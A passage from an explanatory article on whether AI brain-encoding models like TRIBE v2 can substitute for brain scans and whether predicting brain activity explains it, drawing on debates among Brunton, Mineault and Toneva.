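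An error of this kind is systematic, like the bias in language models' estimates of people's judgments, so averaging doesn't remove it. Suppose single recordings scatter around the true average response with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the model's prediction is off by 0.2, which is much closer than a typical single recording. Averaging recordings from 25 people reduces the typical error to 0.1, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.05, but running the model 100 times leaves its error at 0.2.

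Laboratories that use the same model also share its systematic errors. If ten laboratories scan different people and reach the same conclusion, their agreement is evidence, because their random errors would be unlikely to coincide. Ten laboratories running the same experiment on TRIBE v2 would all wrongly find that the visual cortex has no map of position, so their agreement would add no evidence.

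A good score on films doesn't show how large the systematic error will be in a new experiment. The group score averages over everything that happens in a film, while an experiment usually isolates one difference, such as left versus right. A model can predict the overall response well and still fail to predict the difference the researcher is studying.

### Does predicting the brain explain it?

Even a perfect substitute for a scan would only tell researchers what the brain does, and many want to know how. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that models trained on vast amounts of brain data will keep improving, as language models did. On 11 November 2026, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate in which the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault discuss whether a model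 that predicts brain activity also helps to explain the brain, and whether an explanation has to include the body.

Brunton's own research gives a reason for doubt. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a simulation of a worm's nervous system to a simulation of a fly's body. They then trained an artificial neural network to translate the output of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated animal walked much like a real fly because the trained network had made up for the wrong nervous system. The researchers stress that this taught them nothing about worms or flies. They conclude that a model can reproduce behaviour accurately without representing the biology accurately, although they think virtual animals can be useful if each part is based on real measurements.

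Predictions in other sciences can also be accurate without capturing the underlying laws. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes a transformer that learned to predict the movements of planets from simulated orbits but didn't discover the laws behind them. Medieval astronomers didn't know those laws either, but for a thousand years they predicted the planets' positions with circles upon circles. Similarly, when people watch videos, TRIBE v2's predictions are most accurate in the visual cortex, but the model lacks the map of position around which the early visual cortex is organised.

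Mineault is more hopeful about AI's influence on neuroscience in *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (2026), which reviews forecasts that neuroscientists made in 2014. He argues that the field now has better atlases, tools and models, thanks partly to advances in AI, and that efforts to build tools have been worthwhile even when the method first proposed didn't work. He adds that people are very bad at predicting technologies that improve exponentially. By this reasoning, it would be rash to dismiss predictive models just because the current ones explain little. He is less hopeful about medicine, where he finds it still hard to turn neuroscience into treatments.

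A model can also help with explanation more directly, because researchers can take it apart in ways they can't with a person. d'Ascoli and colleagues retrained TRIBE v2 with only video, only sound or only text, and compared how well each version predicted each part of the cortex. Combining all three helped most around the junction of the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes, where it raised the score by up to 50 percent over the best single input. This suggests that the region combines information from several senses. The researchers also split the model's shared final layer into five statistically independent components, which resembled the brain's known hearing, language, motion, visual and default networks.

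These results mostly recover what neuroscientists already knew, and they show which information goes with activity in which region, not how neurons process it. But Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, argues for going further. She accepts that nobody built these models to explain the brain, and proposes experimenting on them as biologists experiment on fruit flies or mice. A researcher could change one part of a model, see which predictions get worse, and use the result to decide what to test in people.

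Such findings may still be hard to turn into an explanation that a person can grasp. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* contrasts these models with Newton's laws, which are simple enough to help a child understand why he spins faster on a chair when he pulls in his arms. It may not be possible to summarize a network with millions of adjustable numbers so briefly.

The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that brains evolved together with the bodies they control, and that models which leave out the body will misrepresent what the brain does. d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that TRIBE v2 treats the brain as a passive observer. Even film viewers act a little, since they choose where to look, but the omission matters more in experiments where people make decisions or move. However, Brunton's sphinx shows that adding a body doesn't by itself make a model realistic.

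The debate matters to anyone hoping to replace scans, because knowing why a model works helps predict where it will fail. d'Ascoli and colleagues foresaw the trouble with visual position because they knew the model averages over the picture. Nobody had a comparable reason to expect that the map of pitch would be missing, and Strawa noticed its absence only because earlier scans of people had shown what the map should look like.
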